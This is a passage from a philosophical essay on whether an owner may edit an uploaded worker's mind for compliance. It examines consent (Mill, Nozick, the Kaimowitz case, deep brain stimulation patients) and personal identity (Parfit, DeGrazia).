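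This standard gives different results for Dana's three edits. Making her more tolerant of monotony needn't affect her self-respect, since the custodian presumably doesn't mind wiping tables. Making her less assertive probably would, if she began to let people treat her unfairly. The effect of removing her wish to leave depends on whether the wish would return if things got worse. If she asked to go after the owner doubled her hours, she would still be looking after her own interests, but if she stayed content whatever the owner did to her, she would be much closer to Klara.

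Most owners would want the more complete edit, because a worker who still leaves when mistreated limits what they can do to her. But losing self-respect doesn't fully explain what is wrong with editing Dana. An owner could remove her wish to leave and keep her as proud and touchy as ever about everything else. She would then respect herself in a life her owner had picked for her, rather like Beth.

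### Don't parents and employers do the same?

People don't choose the influences that form them. Parents teach their children to be polite and honest, schools teach them to sit still, and call centres train their staff to stay cheerful with rude customers. Historical theories of autonomy would be useless if they implied that everyone shaped in these ways lacked autonomy. The owner can therefore ask why an edit that makes Dana more patient is any worse than the schooling that taught her to finish her homework.

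An edit can't be worse than an upbringing just because it changes the brain directly instead of through experience. Bales opens his paper with the Deltas, the servant caste in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Their keepers show them flowers as babies and then give them electric shocks, so that they will grow up to hate nature and keep the factories busy. This conditioning works only through experience, but it is still appalling. De Marco imagines a new way of teaching that changes offenders as much as any brain treatment would. If it fully engages their ability to judge for themselves, it doesn't make their later actions unfree.

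Three other differences explain these cases better: whether the influence gives the person reasons, whether she has a chance to resist it, and whom it is meant to benefit.

| Influence | Does it give her reasons? | Can she resist? | Who is it for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary upbringing | Few at first, more as she grows | Increasingly | Mainly the child |
| Job training | Usually | Yes: she can object, ignore it or resign | Employer and worker |
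| The Deltas' conditioning | No | No | The higher castes |
| A speech the owner has tested on 500 copies of her | Yes, perhaps good ones | Hardly, because the owner chose the speech that works on her | The owner |
| A compliance edit | No | Not during the edit, and perhaps a little afterwards | The owner |

None of these differences is decisive by itself. A toddler can't weigh reasons for sharing her toys, but her parents are acting mainly for her sake, and she will be able to reject their values when she is older. Employers train people mostly for their own profit, which is acceptable because a trainee can argue or quit. Basic training for conscripts is harder to justify, because the army wants them to obey without asking for reasons, they can't leave, and the training is mainly for other people's benefit. Many people don't accept it at all, and those who do usually appeal to a grave public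 need, such as defending the country, but Dana's owner can't appeal to any such need.

The well-rehearsed speech is also troubling, although it involves no editing. An ordinary employee might win an argument with her manager, but Dana's owner has already lost this one hundreds of times to copies she will never hear about, and gives her only the version she can't answer. Even if every sentence of it is true, she has little chance to disagree. Switching from editing to persuasion therefore doesn't resolve an owner's moral doubts.

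An owner could do much better on all three counts. Suppose Dana complains that the checks are wearing her out. The owner explains what an edit for patience would do and what it would earn, shares the gains with her, and lets her try it for a month with the right to go back. That would be more like an optional training course than what the dean did to Beth. But she would have to be free to say no, and if she did, the owner would have to leave her unedited, even if she stayed bored.

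## Could the worker's consent make it permissible?

A patient's agreement allows a surgeon to make a cut that would otherwise be an assault. Dana's agreement might likewise allow her owner to make an edit that would otherwise wrong her. Doctors and judges have worked out in some detail when agreement has this effect. Their hardest cases involve patients who are locked up, or treatments that change what a patient wants.

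### What valid consent requires

Consent to a medical procedure is valid only if the patient has the capacity to decide, knows what the procedure involves, agrees voluntarily, and can change her mind.

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 defines capacity in England and Wales. Meier and D'Sa (2025) explain in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* that, to have capacity, a patient must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it up and communicate her decision. The test covers one decision at a time, so a patient may be able to agree to a simple treatment but not to a complicated one.

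The other conditions are in the Nuremberg Code, ten principles that American judges set out in 1947 at the trial of Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners. Researchers must tell a subject what an experiment is for, how long it will last and what it might do to her. Her agreement must be free from force, fraud, deceit and duress, and she must be able to stop if she feels she cannot go on.

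An edit could change a person's decision without changing whether she passes the test of capacity. Meier and D'Sa imagine a woman with Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer. Electrodes in her brain help her move but lower her mood. With the current on, she chooses a simple operation that leaves the cancer in place. With it off, she feels more confident and chooses a harder operation that might remove the cancer. She has capacity both times. Dana could also pass the test before and after an edit, yet give opposite answers about whether she wants it.

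The right to withdraw consent can also become useless. A patient who dislikes a drug can stop taking it. But if Dana's owner removed her wish to leave and promised to restore it whenever she asked, she would probably have no desire to ask.

### Can the scan subject sign for the upload?

Consent looks most convincing before the scan, when Dana still has a body, a lawyer and a job to go back to. Suppose a company offers her family $300,000 for the right to edit the upload however it likes. Dana studies the contract for a month, understands it and signs. When the upload wakes, she remembers signing but says she has changed her mind.

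John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), thought people should generally keep their agreements, but he made an exception for someone who sells himself into slavery. The usual reason for respecting a person's choices is respect for his liberty, and this choice gives up all his later liberty. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom can't require that a person be "free not to be free". He also thought that a person's choice is evidence that he finds what he chose desirable, or at least bearable. This evidence is weak in Dana's case because the woman who signs has never been an upload.

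Robert Nozick took the opposite view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asked whether a free system would let someone sell himself into slavery and answered, "I believe that it would." Libertarians can argue that people own themselves and may therefore sell themselves, even if doing so is foolish. Six American states had laws allowing something like this in the decade before the Civil War. Louisiana passed one in 1859 that let free Black people choose a master and become slaves for life. Free Black people in the South then faced harsh restrictions and threats of expulsion, so anyone who chose slavery under these laws may have had no decent alternative.

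Even on Nozick's view, Dana can sell only what belongs to her. If the upload is a different person, Dana had no right to sign on her behalf. If the upload is Dana, she is a capable adult who has changed her mind, and the law seldom forces such a person to keep a promise about her own body or work. Meier and D'Sa note that an earlier decision cannot bind a patient who has the capacity to make a new one. Courts in common-law countries may order someone who walks out of a job to pay damages, but they do not usually order her to do the work. Dana might have to repay the company's $300,000, but that would not entitle the company to edit her.

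People who expect to lose capacity can sometimes bind themselves in advance. Ethicists call some of these arrangements Ulysses contracts, after Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens' song and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. A woman with bipolar disorder might ask her doctors to admit her to hospital during her next manic episode, even if she objects at the time. Dana could reasonably make a similar arrangement if she feared that uploading would leave her too confused to agree to treatment. The company's contract is different because it would override an upload who is calm and thinking clearly, and would do so for the company's profit.

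Parfit described a harder case in *Reasons and Persons*. A young Russian in the nineteenth century expects to inherit large estates and, because of his socialist ideals, wants to give the land to the peasants. He worries that his ideals will fade before he inherits, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of her husband as no longer existing and of the man who asks as a corrupted later self. In middle age he does ask. Parfit thinks she might plausibly feel that only the young man could release her from the promise, and that he is no longer there.

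The company could compare itself to the wife and claim that it is being loyal to the woman who signed. But the Russian gives away only his land, and the middle-aged man remains free to live as he likes, whereas Dana's contract gives away control of the later woman's mind. The Russian also wants to protect his values from change, while the company wants permission to change Dana's. His example would be more useful to someone trying to protect her. Before an edit, Dana could ask a friend not to believe her if she later says she is happy to stay. The friend would then have a reason to keep seeking her release, much as the wife has a reason to refuse her husband's later request.

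### Can someone consent while another person controls her life?

Once Dana is running on her owner's computer, her agreement raises the problems that judges of the Wayne County Circuit Court considered in *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health for the State of Michigan* (1973). Law Quadrangle, the University of Michigan law school's magazine, describes it as the first court case to consider whether psychosurgery (brain surgery intended to change behaviour or emotions) was proper.

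The patient, whom the judges called John Doe, had spent more than 17 years in a state hospital. He had been charged with murdering and raping a student nurse, but in 1955 a county court committed him as a "criminal sexual psychopath" without a criminal trial. In 1972 two doctors at a Detroit clinic planned to study uncontrollable aggression in 24 such patients by comparing a drug that acts on male hormones with surgery on the amygdala, a small region deep in the brain. Doe turned out to be the only suitable candidate for the surgery.

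Doe's consent appeared thorough. He and his parents signed consent forms. One committee approved the science, and a second, made up of a law professor, a priest and an accountant, also gave its approval. The doctors planned to put electrodes into his brain in mid-January 1973, but earlier that month Kaimowitz, who brought the case, learned of the plan and alerted a newspaper. The state soon withdrew the funding. The judges found Doe's detention unconstitutional and ordered his release, but they still decided whether any patient held against his will could consent to such an operation.

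They ruled that he could not, because consent has to be competent, knowing and voluntary, and each of these was in doubt:

- **Competence.** Doe was intelligent enough to understand the proposal, but the hospital had made nearly every important decision for him for 17 years. He testified how extraordinary it was for a doctor to ask what he wanted.
- **Knowledge.** Nobody knew enough about the operation's effects to inform him properly.
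- **Voluntariness.** His release might depend on pleasing the staff, who also decided whether he could have a lamp in his room or go on a picnic with his family. He had agreed partly to show that he was cooperative.

The doctors' lawyer argued that a competent doctor can get almost any patient to agree to almost anything, so hospital patients never truly volunteer. The judges accepted that patients can validly agree to ordinary operations, but they required stronger consent when a procedure was experimental, dangerous and intrusive. The defence also pointed out that thirteen other patients had written that they did not want the surgery, which seemed to show that patients could refuse. This did not convince the judges, because nobody had shown that the staff had tried to persuade those thirteen. They added that a parent or guardian could not give consent that the patient himself could not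 give.

Dana's owner has even more power over her than the hospital had over Doe. The owner controls whether she runs, whom she meets and how comfortable her surroundings are, so she might agree to an edit just to be treated better. Some of the court's other reasons would apply less strongly, because the judges were considering irreversible experimental surgery, whereas the owner might have tested the edit thoroughly and be able to undo it. But even if the edit were safe and reversible, she might not have agreed to it freely.

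A rule that no captive can ever consent would also prevent captives from accepting treatment they want. Doe remained interested in the operation after the case began. If Dana had severe panic attacks, the rule would bar her from accepting treatment for them. A national commission's more flexible recommendations, published in the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Use of Psychosurgery in Practice and Research* (1977), would limit psychosurgery to meeting an individual patient's health needs and add safeguards for prisoners, children and people in mental institutions. California also allowed psychosurgery with restrictions. The rules described in *Aden v. Younger* (1976) let detained patients refuse it and let those who consented in writing withdraw at any time. By the commission's standard, Dana could agree to treatment for panic, but her agreement would not justify an edit meant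 to raise profits.

Philosophers have since debated whether a state may offer prisoners drugs or brain stimulation in return for early release. Supporters can point out that a prisoner who refuses is no worse off, because he serves the sentence he already has. Opponents can reply that a prisoner desperate to get out will agree to almost anything. But desperation alone doesn't invalidate consent, since doctors accept a dying cancer patient's agreement to surgery even though she may be desperate too.

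A better test is whether the person making the offer has any right to impose the alternative. In a 1969 essay on coercion, Nozick imagined a master who beats his slave every morning and one day promises to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer when compared with the usual routine, but a threat when compared with how the master ought to behave, which is not to beat the slave at all. Nozick thought the second comparison was the right one, because the slave would prefer a life without beatings to the usual routine.

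By this test, early release may be a genuine offer to a prisoner serving a just sentence. For John Doe, release in return for surgery would have been closer to a threat, because the state had no right to detain him. Dana is in Doe's position if her owner has no right to keep her. In that case, an owner who promises her free weekends in return for accepting an edit offers her only a small part of the freedom she should already have.

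The owner's profit is a further reason for caution. Mill discussed people who make a living by encouraging others to do things that may be bad for them, such as the keepers of gambling houses. He was unsure whether the law should punish them, but he saw considerable force in the argument that people should make such choices as free as possible from the influence of persuaders who stand to gain. The owner stands to gain from Dana's consent, and would be very well prepared to persuade Dana after rehearsing the request on hundreds of copies.

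### Consent that the owner has produced

Engineered consent is consent that a person gives because someone shaped her to give it. Suppose Dana's owner makes her slightly more agreeable and then asks her to accept a stronger edit. Dana says yes, and the owner repeats the process. By the tenth round, she gladly accepts an edit that removes her wish to leave. She agreed to every edit except the first, but the original Dana would have refused them all.

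Bostrom and Shulman propose that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should use it for work without that consent. They also think that consent doesn't reliably protect even an AI as capable as a human adult, particularly when the consent has been engineered. They therefore advise against making minds that will probably lead wretched lives, even if those minds would be glad to exist. Under this advice, Dana's owner would need her signature, but somebody would also have to check how well her life was going.

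People who freely choose their own edits could also become trapped by them. Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone may fail to foresee the drawbacks of changing her motives, and that the new motives may then make her unwilling to reverse the change. For example, to sleep better, an upload might weaken her ambition, then later find her life empty but no longer care enough to do anything about it. Nobody would have engineered her consent, but her later acceptance of the change would be poor evidence that she had chosen well.

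Bradley and Saad find four difficulties in the idea that Emma, the emulation in their story, could consent to the training that shapes her. The first is that if the training produces her consent, she can't have given it before the training started. An uploaded adult largely avoids this problem because she can make decisions before anyone edits her. Dana's owner could ask her first, but she would probably say no.

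The company also has to deceive Emma constantly to find out how she behaves when she thinks a situation is real, so it cannot properly inform her. Dana's owner would face the same problem when staging disputes to test an edit. As a partial solution, Dana could agree beforehand that some of the coming month's disputes will be staged, as patients in a drug trial agree not to know whether they are taking a placebo. That would be reasonable for a short trial, but it would not justify deceiving her about her situation for years.

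Bradley and Saad next argue that the standard of proof for consent should be higher when a procedure would normally harm someone severely and mainly benefits other people. For example, doctors need much stronger evidence of consent from a person donating a kidney to a stranger than from a patient having a routine treatment for her own good. A compliance edit resembles the donation because most of the benefit goes to somebody else. The comparison understates the pressure on the worker, since a donor can usually walk away from the hospital, and the stranger who needs the kidney does not control her home and her job.

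Finally, consent has to last. Emma's mind changes so drastically during training that her agreement at one stage doesn't guarantee her agreement at the next. Dana might accept an edit meant to make her more patient in January and discover in March that she has also stopped caring whether her work is any good. The owner could keep asking whether she still agrees, but the edit may have affected her answer.

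### A patient who chose between two states of mind

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a real version of this problem that Dutch doctors faced. A 62-year-old man became manic from deep brain stimulation three years after starting it for severe Parkinson's disease. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser did not help. Adjusting the current restored his judgement, but his physical symptoms became so bad that he could not leave his bed. His doctors could find no setting that gave him both a clear mind and the ability to move.

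He could live in a nursing home, clear-headed and bedridden, or in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself. With the stimulation off, the doctors judged him competent to decide, so they asked him then. He chose the stimulation and the ward, and they had him legally committed, as he wished.

*No going back?* (Pugh 2019) uses the Dutch patient's case to show how someone can consent to a change that she could not otherwise imagine. The philosopher Laurie Paul calls an experience transformative if it is radically new to a person and fundamentally changes her. If nobody can know beforehand what such a change will be like, it is hard to see how anyone could give informed consent to it. The Dutch patient had already experienced both states, and his doctors could switch between them, so he knew far more about his options than someone considering permanent brain surgery.

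Philosophers disagree about why his choice deserved respect. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (Richter, 2026) reports that Kraemer explains a case of this kind by authenticity, or being true to oneself, while Glannon explains it by autonomy. Richter considers such interpretations somewhat speculative and notes that Kraemer relies on one patient's testimony. But the doctors' procedure is useful whichever explanation is right. Dana's owner could let her try an edit for a month, undo it, and ask her to decide while she still remembers the month clearly. Restoring her old file would not work, because she would forget the trial.

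The Dutch patient's consent is also more convincing than Dana's because his illness forced the choice on him, his doctors were trying to help him, and both options were bad in ways nobody could fix. Dana's owner could fix her problem at any time by giving her different work or letting her go.

Pugh adds that reversibility is most valuable when the patient can control when a change begins and ends. A saved copy of Dana's file makes an edit reversible, but the owner holds the copy. Unless Dana can have the edit undone without the owner's permission, she depends on the goodwill of the person who profits from the edit.

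The doctors at least knew when to ask their patient, because he was competent in only one of the two states. Dana might be competent both before and after her edit and give different answers. Meier and D’Sa discuss five ways to proceed when this happens to a patient:

| Approach | What it would mean for Dana |
|---|---|
| Follow the decision she makes in her usual state | The unedited Dana decides at first, but after years of edited life the edited Dana might |
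| Follow her latest decision | The owner could edit her and then ask |
| Follow her earliest decision | The unedited Dana decides, but she knows least about life after the edit |
| Show her the reasons she gave in the other state and ask again | She hears both sides, but always in one state or the other |
| Change the options until she makes the same choice in both states | More varied work might satisfy her with or without the edit |

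Meier and D'Sa do not recommend one approach for every case. They point out that a patient has no neutral state from which to judge, since the stimulator is always either on or off. For Dana, the last approach is the most attractive because it doesn't require anyone to overrule either version of her. Following her latest decision would be the worst, because it would give the owner a reason to edit her without asking and get her approval afterwards.

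### Can a copy speak for the rest?

Doctors cannot consult a patient with her stimulator on and off at the same time. Dana's owner could do something close to this by running an edited copy beside an unedited one and letting them talk. The unedited Dana could ask about things the owner would not think to test, such as whether the edited Dana still phones her friends or laughs at the same jokes.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest a more formal version of this idea, in which an earlier saved state of a digital mind sees the effects of a change and then approves or vetoes it. For example, Dana would agree to a trial, and the owner would save her file and edit one copy. After three months, someone would start the saved Dana, show her how the edited copy had been living, and ask whether she approved of the edit. She would still have the motives she had before the edit, so the edit could not have produced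 her approval.

Someone would first have to agree to be the trial copy, and the owner would have to decide what happens to her afterwards. If the edited copy wants to keep her new character, changing her back would override her wishes, and deleting her would be far worse. An owner who starts a trial should therefore be prepared to keep running the edited copy, even if the unedited Dana vetoes the edit for everyone else.

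The edited copy's approval can't count as consent for the other copies. She knows what life after the edit is like, but the edit may have caused her to approve of it. The unedited copy does not have this bias, but if she will never be edited herself, she might agree too readily on behalf of copies who will be, especially if the owner has promised to free her in return.

Even an unbiased copy can provide only evidence of whether another copy would consent. If ninety-nine copies of Dana accept a dull assignment, the hundredth will probably accept it too, but she hasn't agreed to anything yet. Similarly, a doctor who has operated successfully on one identical twin with her consent must still ask the other.

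A copy's refusal deserves more weight than her approval. If the saved Dana watches the trial and is horrified, the owner has good reason to think the other unedited copies would refuse too. If she approves, the owner still has to ask each of them, however slow that is for ten thousand edits, because each copy is a person who would have to live with the results.

An owner could also get consent by asking many copies of the worker until one agrees. Suppose Dana would agree to an edit only 5% of the time, perhaps when she is tired or unusually trusting. If the owner asked twenty separately run copies, and their answers were independent, the chance of at least one yes would be about 64%. With a hundred copies, it would be over 99%. The owner could then keep a copy who agreed and delete the others. Her agreement would look spontaneous, and nobody would have edited her, but the owner would have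 obtained it by ignoring the refusals.

The date of a copy matters too. If Dana agrees to an edit on Tuesday and her owner copies her on Wednesday, every new copy remembers agreeing, and each can confirm the agreement or withdraw it. But a copy started from Monday's file has never agreed to the edit and has no memory of Dana agreeing, so the owner could not use Dana's agreement to justify editing her.

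### When an upload's consent would count

Dana's consent to an edit would be valid under conditions like these:

- She decides while unedited, or after somebody has undone a trial edit, and nobody has changed her or picked her out from other copies to get a yes.
- She can refuse without losing anything she is entitled to, including the freedom to leave.
- Someone who gains nothing from her answer explains the edit, its risks and who will profit from it. That person also records every refusal, including those of other copies.
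- She has tried the edit herself, or has talked in private with a copy who has.
- She can have the edit reversed without her owner's approval, and an unedited copy who has agreed to do so reviews its effects at fixed dates.
- The edit leaves her able to notice if her life is getting worse, and to object.

An edit that made the month-end checks less tedious could meet all of these conditions. Dana might want it for the same reason people listen to music while ironing. An edit to make her less assertive could qualify if she had long wanted to be calmer, but only if she could still refuse an improper payment and complain about her own treatment.

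Removing her wish to leave would almost certainly fail the last condition, because that wish would prompt her to get out if things went wrong. A free upload might still consent to a weaker edit. For example, if she had chosen work she believed in but was too restless to settle into it, she could ask for an edit that reduced her restlessness but let it return if her hours rose or her pay fell.

The freedom to leave is the hardest condition for an owner to accept. If Dana can take her file to another computer whenever she likes, her owner is more like an employer, who might get her valid consent to an edit by offering better pay. An owner who won't let her leave can't get valid consent, however much pay they offer.

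## Is the changed worker still the same person?

Dana's consent can justify an edit only if the woman who agrees is also the woman who lives with the result. That is in doubt because engineers first turned a brain into a program, and an owner then changed the program. Psychologists have run experiments on how people judge such cases, but the arguments below come from philosophers.

### Is the upload the scan subject?

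Bostrom and Shulman think an emulation can count as survival for the scanned person, much as waking from a coma does. In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Kent (2019) cautions that an emulation could be conscious and still not be the same person, because science may yet discover facts about identity that nobody can now imagine. He compares this with fatherhood. Before anyone knew about genes, if a child's mother had had several partners, people could reasonably have thought that the father was simply the man who took on the role. The discovery of DNA added a further fact, genetic parentage, that many people and societies now care about.

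Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that either both procedures preserve the person or neither does. Some people would say that a patient survives if tiny devices replace her neurons one at a time over several years, but that she dies and leaves a copy if engineers scan and destroy her brain and build the same artificial brain elsewhere. Wiley and Koene argue that these views are inconsistent, because slow replacement differs from replacing every neuron at once only in speed, and replacing every neuron at once differs from scanning and copying mainly in where the new brain ends up. Their argument doesn't establish whether the person survives.

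This uncertainty does little to help Dana's owner. Even if the biological Dana died during the scan, the upload who woke up has her own wish to leave, and she is the one the owner edits. In the rest of this section, "Dana" means the upload.

### Two meanings of "the same person"

After the edits, a friend might say that Dana isn't the same person any more. DeGrazia (2005), in *Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity*, distinguishes two things this could mean. Numerical identity is being one and the same thing over time. A flower that grows, changes colour and wilts is numerically the same flower throughout. Narrative identity is a person's conception of herself, which includes her central values, her implicit life story, and the people, activities and roles she identifies with. DeGrazia follows the philosopher Marya Schechtman in connecting narrative identity with identity crises, such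 as when a teenager asks "Who am I?" because he is trying to work out what matters most to him.

DeGrazia was writing about people who use drugs and other technologies to improve themselves. If an antidepressant changes someone's personality in important ways, he argues, she is still the same individual. She remembers her life before the drug and keeps most of her intentions and attitudes. Critics sometimes argue that these technologies are gravely wrong because they alter a person's identity, and altering someone's identity is a grave matter. DeGrazia replies that this argument uses "identity" in two senses. The drug alters narrative identity, but only the loss of numerical identity is obviously grave.

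Dana is numerically the same person after the edit, but her owner would make the opposite mistake by concluding from this that nothing serious has happened to her. Narrative identity includes much of what people care about in their lives. DeGrazia sees nothing wrong in changing it when the person freely agrees, but Dana has not agreed.

An edit could also leave a gap in Dana's life story. *Personal Identity Theory*, a chapter of a book on bioethics, discusses Farah Focquaert and Maartje Schermer's worry that treatments acting directly on the brain could change a patient's character abruptly, in ways that have little to do with her life so far. The patient might not even notice. Dana would remember asking to leave, but nothing in her memory would explain why she stopped wanting to. In *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative*, an interview published by niin & näin, Schechtman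 compares personal identity to a piece of music that unfolds over time. A composer can move far from the opening theme, but listeners would notice twenty bars spliced in from another work.

### Bodies, minds and souls

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone numerically the same person over time. They developed most of their theories for beings with bodies, and some of those theories give strange results when applied to software.

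DeGrazia himself favours a biological account, on which each of us is a living human animal and lasts as long as that animal stays alive. An upload is not an animal, so on this account the scan subject could not have become one. The account also gives no rule for whether an upload survives an edit. A related theory requires enough of the same brain to continue. An upload's nearest equivalent to a brain would be the computer's chips. Dana would then die whenever technicians moved her to a new machine, but would survive if they overwrote her with Ruth, the contented payroll analyst, on the old one. Few people would accept either result. Bostrom and Shulman, for instance, think a move between computers can give a digital mind everything it has reason to want from survival.

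On a mind-based account, a person lasts as long as her capacity for consciousness does. *Personal Identity Theory* treats this and the biological account as the two serious contenders. If the mind-based account applied to uploads, Dana would survive any edit that left her conscious, even one that gave her Ruth's whole character. But it is unclear when a program that someone has stopped, copied and restarted still has one and the same capacity.

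Others have thought that a person is a soul, a purely mental thing separate from the brain. According to *Personal Identity*, nearly all current theorists reject souls, though the philosopher Richard Swinburne is an exception. If uploads had souls, nobody could find out whether Dana's stayed with her through every change of character or left at the first edit.

Schechtman more recently proposed a social account in which a person persists partly because other people go on treating her as a particular member of their community. *Personal Identity Theory* objects that other people's recognition is too unstable to determine whether someone exists. This objection is especially strong for owned uploads. If recognition were enough to determine whether Dana still exists, her owner could threaten her existence by changing the name on her file and blocking her friends' calls.

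### Parfit's psychological criterion

Psychological theories suit uploads better, because an upload keeps the scan subject's psychology and nothing of her body. The best-known version is in *Reasons and Persons*, where Parfit (1984) starts from John Locke's suggestion that memory makes someone the same person over time. Taken literally, this can't be right, because people forget things they have done. Parfit therefore adds other kinds of link and lets the links form chains. He uses three ideas:

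- **Connectedness** is the holding of direct links between a person at two times. She may remember an earlier experience, carry out an earlier intention, or still have an earlier belief, desire or character trait. Connectedness comes in degrees.
- **Strong connectedness** means having enough of these links. Over any day, there must be at least half as many as hold over every day in the life of nearly every actual person.
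- **Continuity** is the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. As Parfit (1973) defined it in an earlier essay, it has no degrees.

Strong connectedness can't be the same thing as identity. If Dana today is the same person as Dana last year, and Dana last year is the same person as Dana at 20, then Dana today is the same person as Dana at 20. Strong connectedness does not carry over in this way, because Dana has thousands of links to herself yesterday but far fewer to herself at 20. A chain of strongly connected days still joins the two, so she is continuous with her younger self.

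On Parfit's criterion, a later person is the same as an earlier one if she is continuous with her, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and nobody else is continuous with the earlier person. The right kind of cause could be the normal cause, any reliable cause, or any cause. If it must be the normal cause, radical and unwanted changes from "direct tampering with the brain" break continuity of character, though the same changes would not break it if ageing produced them. Parfit prefers the wider versions. He compares an unusual cause to artificial eyes, which would be as good as natural ones if they gave the same visual experiences and equally true beliefs.

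Under the wider versions of the psychological continuity view, an upload can be the scanned person, because copying a file reliably preserves memories and character. But if an edit removes a psychological link to the earlier person, that link is still missing under these versions.

### Replacing every trait at once

Suppose Dana has 1,000 direct links to herself the day before, about the usual number. Memories and skills make up 800, and traits, desires and values make up the other 200. Overnight, the owner replaces all 200 with Ruth's. Dana wakes with 80% of her links, well above the 50% she needs, so by a simple count she has survived, but with another woman's entire character. Her original three edits might remove only a dozen links, which would leave her far above the threshold.

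But a simple count may underrate character. Parfit himself would rather lose his memory than have surgery that gave him "a quite different and obnoxious character". If each trait or value counted five times as much as a memory or skill, Dana's 200 lost links would count as 1,000, and she would keep only 800 out of 1,800, or 44%. Any weight above four would put her below the threshold. No one knows whether there is a right weight, or what it would be.

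Many of Dana's 800 surviving links also do little to distinguish her from other people. When Parfit discusses people who have almost nothing in common with their distant predecessors, he sets aside general knowledge and abilities such as speaking and swimming. Perhaps 650 of Dana's links are of this kind, including her knowledge of English, arithmetic and payroll rules, which Ruth shares. Dana would then have started with 350 distinctive links and kept 150 of them, or 43%. Parfit doesn't limit his threshold to distinctive links, but this count is closer to what worries Dana's friends.

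### Twenty small edits

The owner could instead change Dana gradually, through twenty edits that each keep a random 90% of her current links and replace the rest. Each edit reduces the share of links that go back to the original Dana by a tenth, so after *n* edits that share is 0.9ⁿ.

| Edits so far | Original links left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 6 | 53% |
| 7 | 48% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |

If the owner makes one edit a day, each day's Dana is strongly connected to the previous day's. Continuity never breaks, so on Parfit's criterion the last Dana is the same person as the first, although they share only about 12% of the original links. That percentage depends on which parts of her mind the edits change. If every edit reworked the same tenth, 90% of the original links would survive all twenty edits, whereas none would be left after ten if each edit replaced a different tenth.

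Timing matters too, because Parfit counts links over each day. If the owner made all twenty edits in one afternoon, only 12% of Dana's links would hold over that day, continuity would break, and she would cease to exist. Seven edits in a day would be enough to do this. But if the owner made six edits one day and the seventh the next morning, Dana would survive, even though she would end up with exactly the same mind as if the owner had made all seven in one day. If Dana ran a hundred times faster than a human brain, it wouldn't be clear whether to count the owner's days or hers.

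Parfit didn't intend his threshold to settle every case, and he admits that nobody can say precisely how many links are enough. In one of his thought experiments, a surgeon has a row of switches, each of which replaces a few of Parfit's memories and traits with Napoleon's. After two switches Parfit is clearly still there, but after all of them the person on the table is wholly like Napoleon. It is hard to believe that any single switch could end his life, but Parfit doesn't conclude that he survives them all. In the middle of the range, he thinks, someone who knew exactly which links would remain would already know everything about what happens to him. The question "Am I about to die?" would still have no answer, just as there may be no answer to whether a few grains of sand are a heap.

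He concedes that this is very hard to believe. If the owner told Dana that tonight's edit would take her halfway to being Ruth, she would want to know whether she was going to wake up. Knowing which 500 links would remain would not seem to answer her question.

Losing most of one's old links isn't in itself a sign of harm. Parfit notes that he has few direct memories of his life twenty years earlier. Wiley and Koene allow identity to be partial but treat survival as all or nothing. A man of eighty might share no identity with the child he once was, yet nobody thinks that the child died. On their view, Dana could survive all twenty edits with only a little of her identity left. But her owner could remove most of her links in twenty nights, whereas the man lost his through decades of living.

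### If an unedited copy is still running

An owner can also copy Dana, edit the copy and leave the original running. Both women are then continuous with the Dana who existed before the copying. Parfit's criterion allows only one continuous successor, so neither is numerically the same person as the earlier Dana. Oddly, this means that whether the edited woman is Dana depends on whether another version is running elsewhere.

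Parfit uses a similar case to argue that identity is not what matters. A surgeon transplants each half of Parfit's brain into the body of a different identical brother. People can survive with half a brain, so he would survive if only one transplant worked. If both work, he can't be two different people, and he thinks the best description is that he is neither. Yet his relation to each of them includes everything that would have counted as survival if the other had not existed, so he argues that regarding this as death would "confuse two with zero".

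Parfit sums up his view of personal identity (PI) as PI = R + U. R is psychological connectedness, continuity or both, with the right kind of cause, and U is the fact that R holds with only one later person. U depends on whether somebody else exists, so it can't make much difference to how good a person's own future is. Parfit concludes that R is what fundamentally matters, and that any cause of R will do.

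The owner therefore can't excuse an edit by saying that Dana is fine on another server. The edited woman began with Dana's memories, friends and wish to leave, and the owner took that wish from her, even though another copy still has it. Bernard Williams suggested that copies of a person might be instances of a single "person-type", as performances of an opera are instances of one work. If "Dana" named such a type, editing one copy might seem not to harm her. But a type is abstract, like a number, as Parfit points out. An abstract thing can't want to leave a job, so the wish the owner removed belonged to the edited woman and not to a type.

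Suppose the owner keeps the unedited Dana only from Monday to Friday, so that she can hand over her work, and then deletes her. Parfit imagines a similar case, in which a machine scans him and builds a replica of him on Mars but fatally damages his heart. He has a few days to live and can talk to the replica by video. Parfit argues that his prospects are about as good as ordinary survival, because the replica split off from him so recently. He admits that this is one of the cases where his view is hardest to believe, and he would not extend it to a replica who had lived separately for forty years. The unedited Dana could also object that her replica no longer wants what she wants.

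Resets raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Parfit had taken sleeping pills that erased his memory of the last part of the evening, and he once found a letter to himself under his razor that he didn't remember writing. If Dana's owner resets her every night, she spends each day in the position he was in during the half hour he later forgot. She can pass a decision on to the next day only by leaving a note, which the owner can delete.

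An unedited file in storage differs from a running copy because nobody is living as the unedited Dana. The file gives someone the chance to continue as that Dana, but the chance is worth little if the owner never intends to run it.

### Altered or replaced?

Bostrom and Shulman warn that security breaches in a largely digital society could lead to "mass murder or alteration". An owner's edit raises the same two possibilities. If Dana survives the edit, the owner has altered her, and she can object to what the owner did to her mind. If she does not survive, the owner has replaced her with a new analyst, who was never different and so can't complain of being changed, and who may be glad to exist. But ending Dana's existence because she wanted to leave and her owner preferred somebody more convenient resembles killing her.

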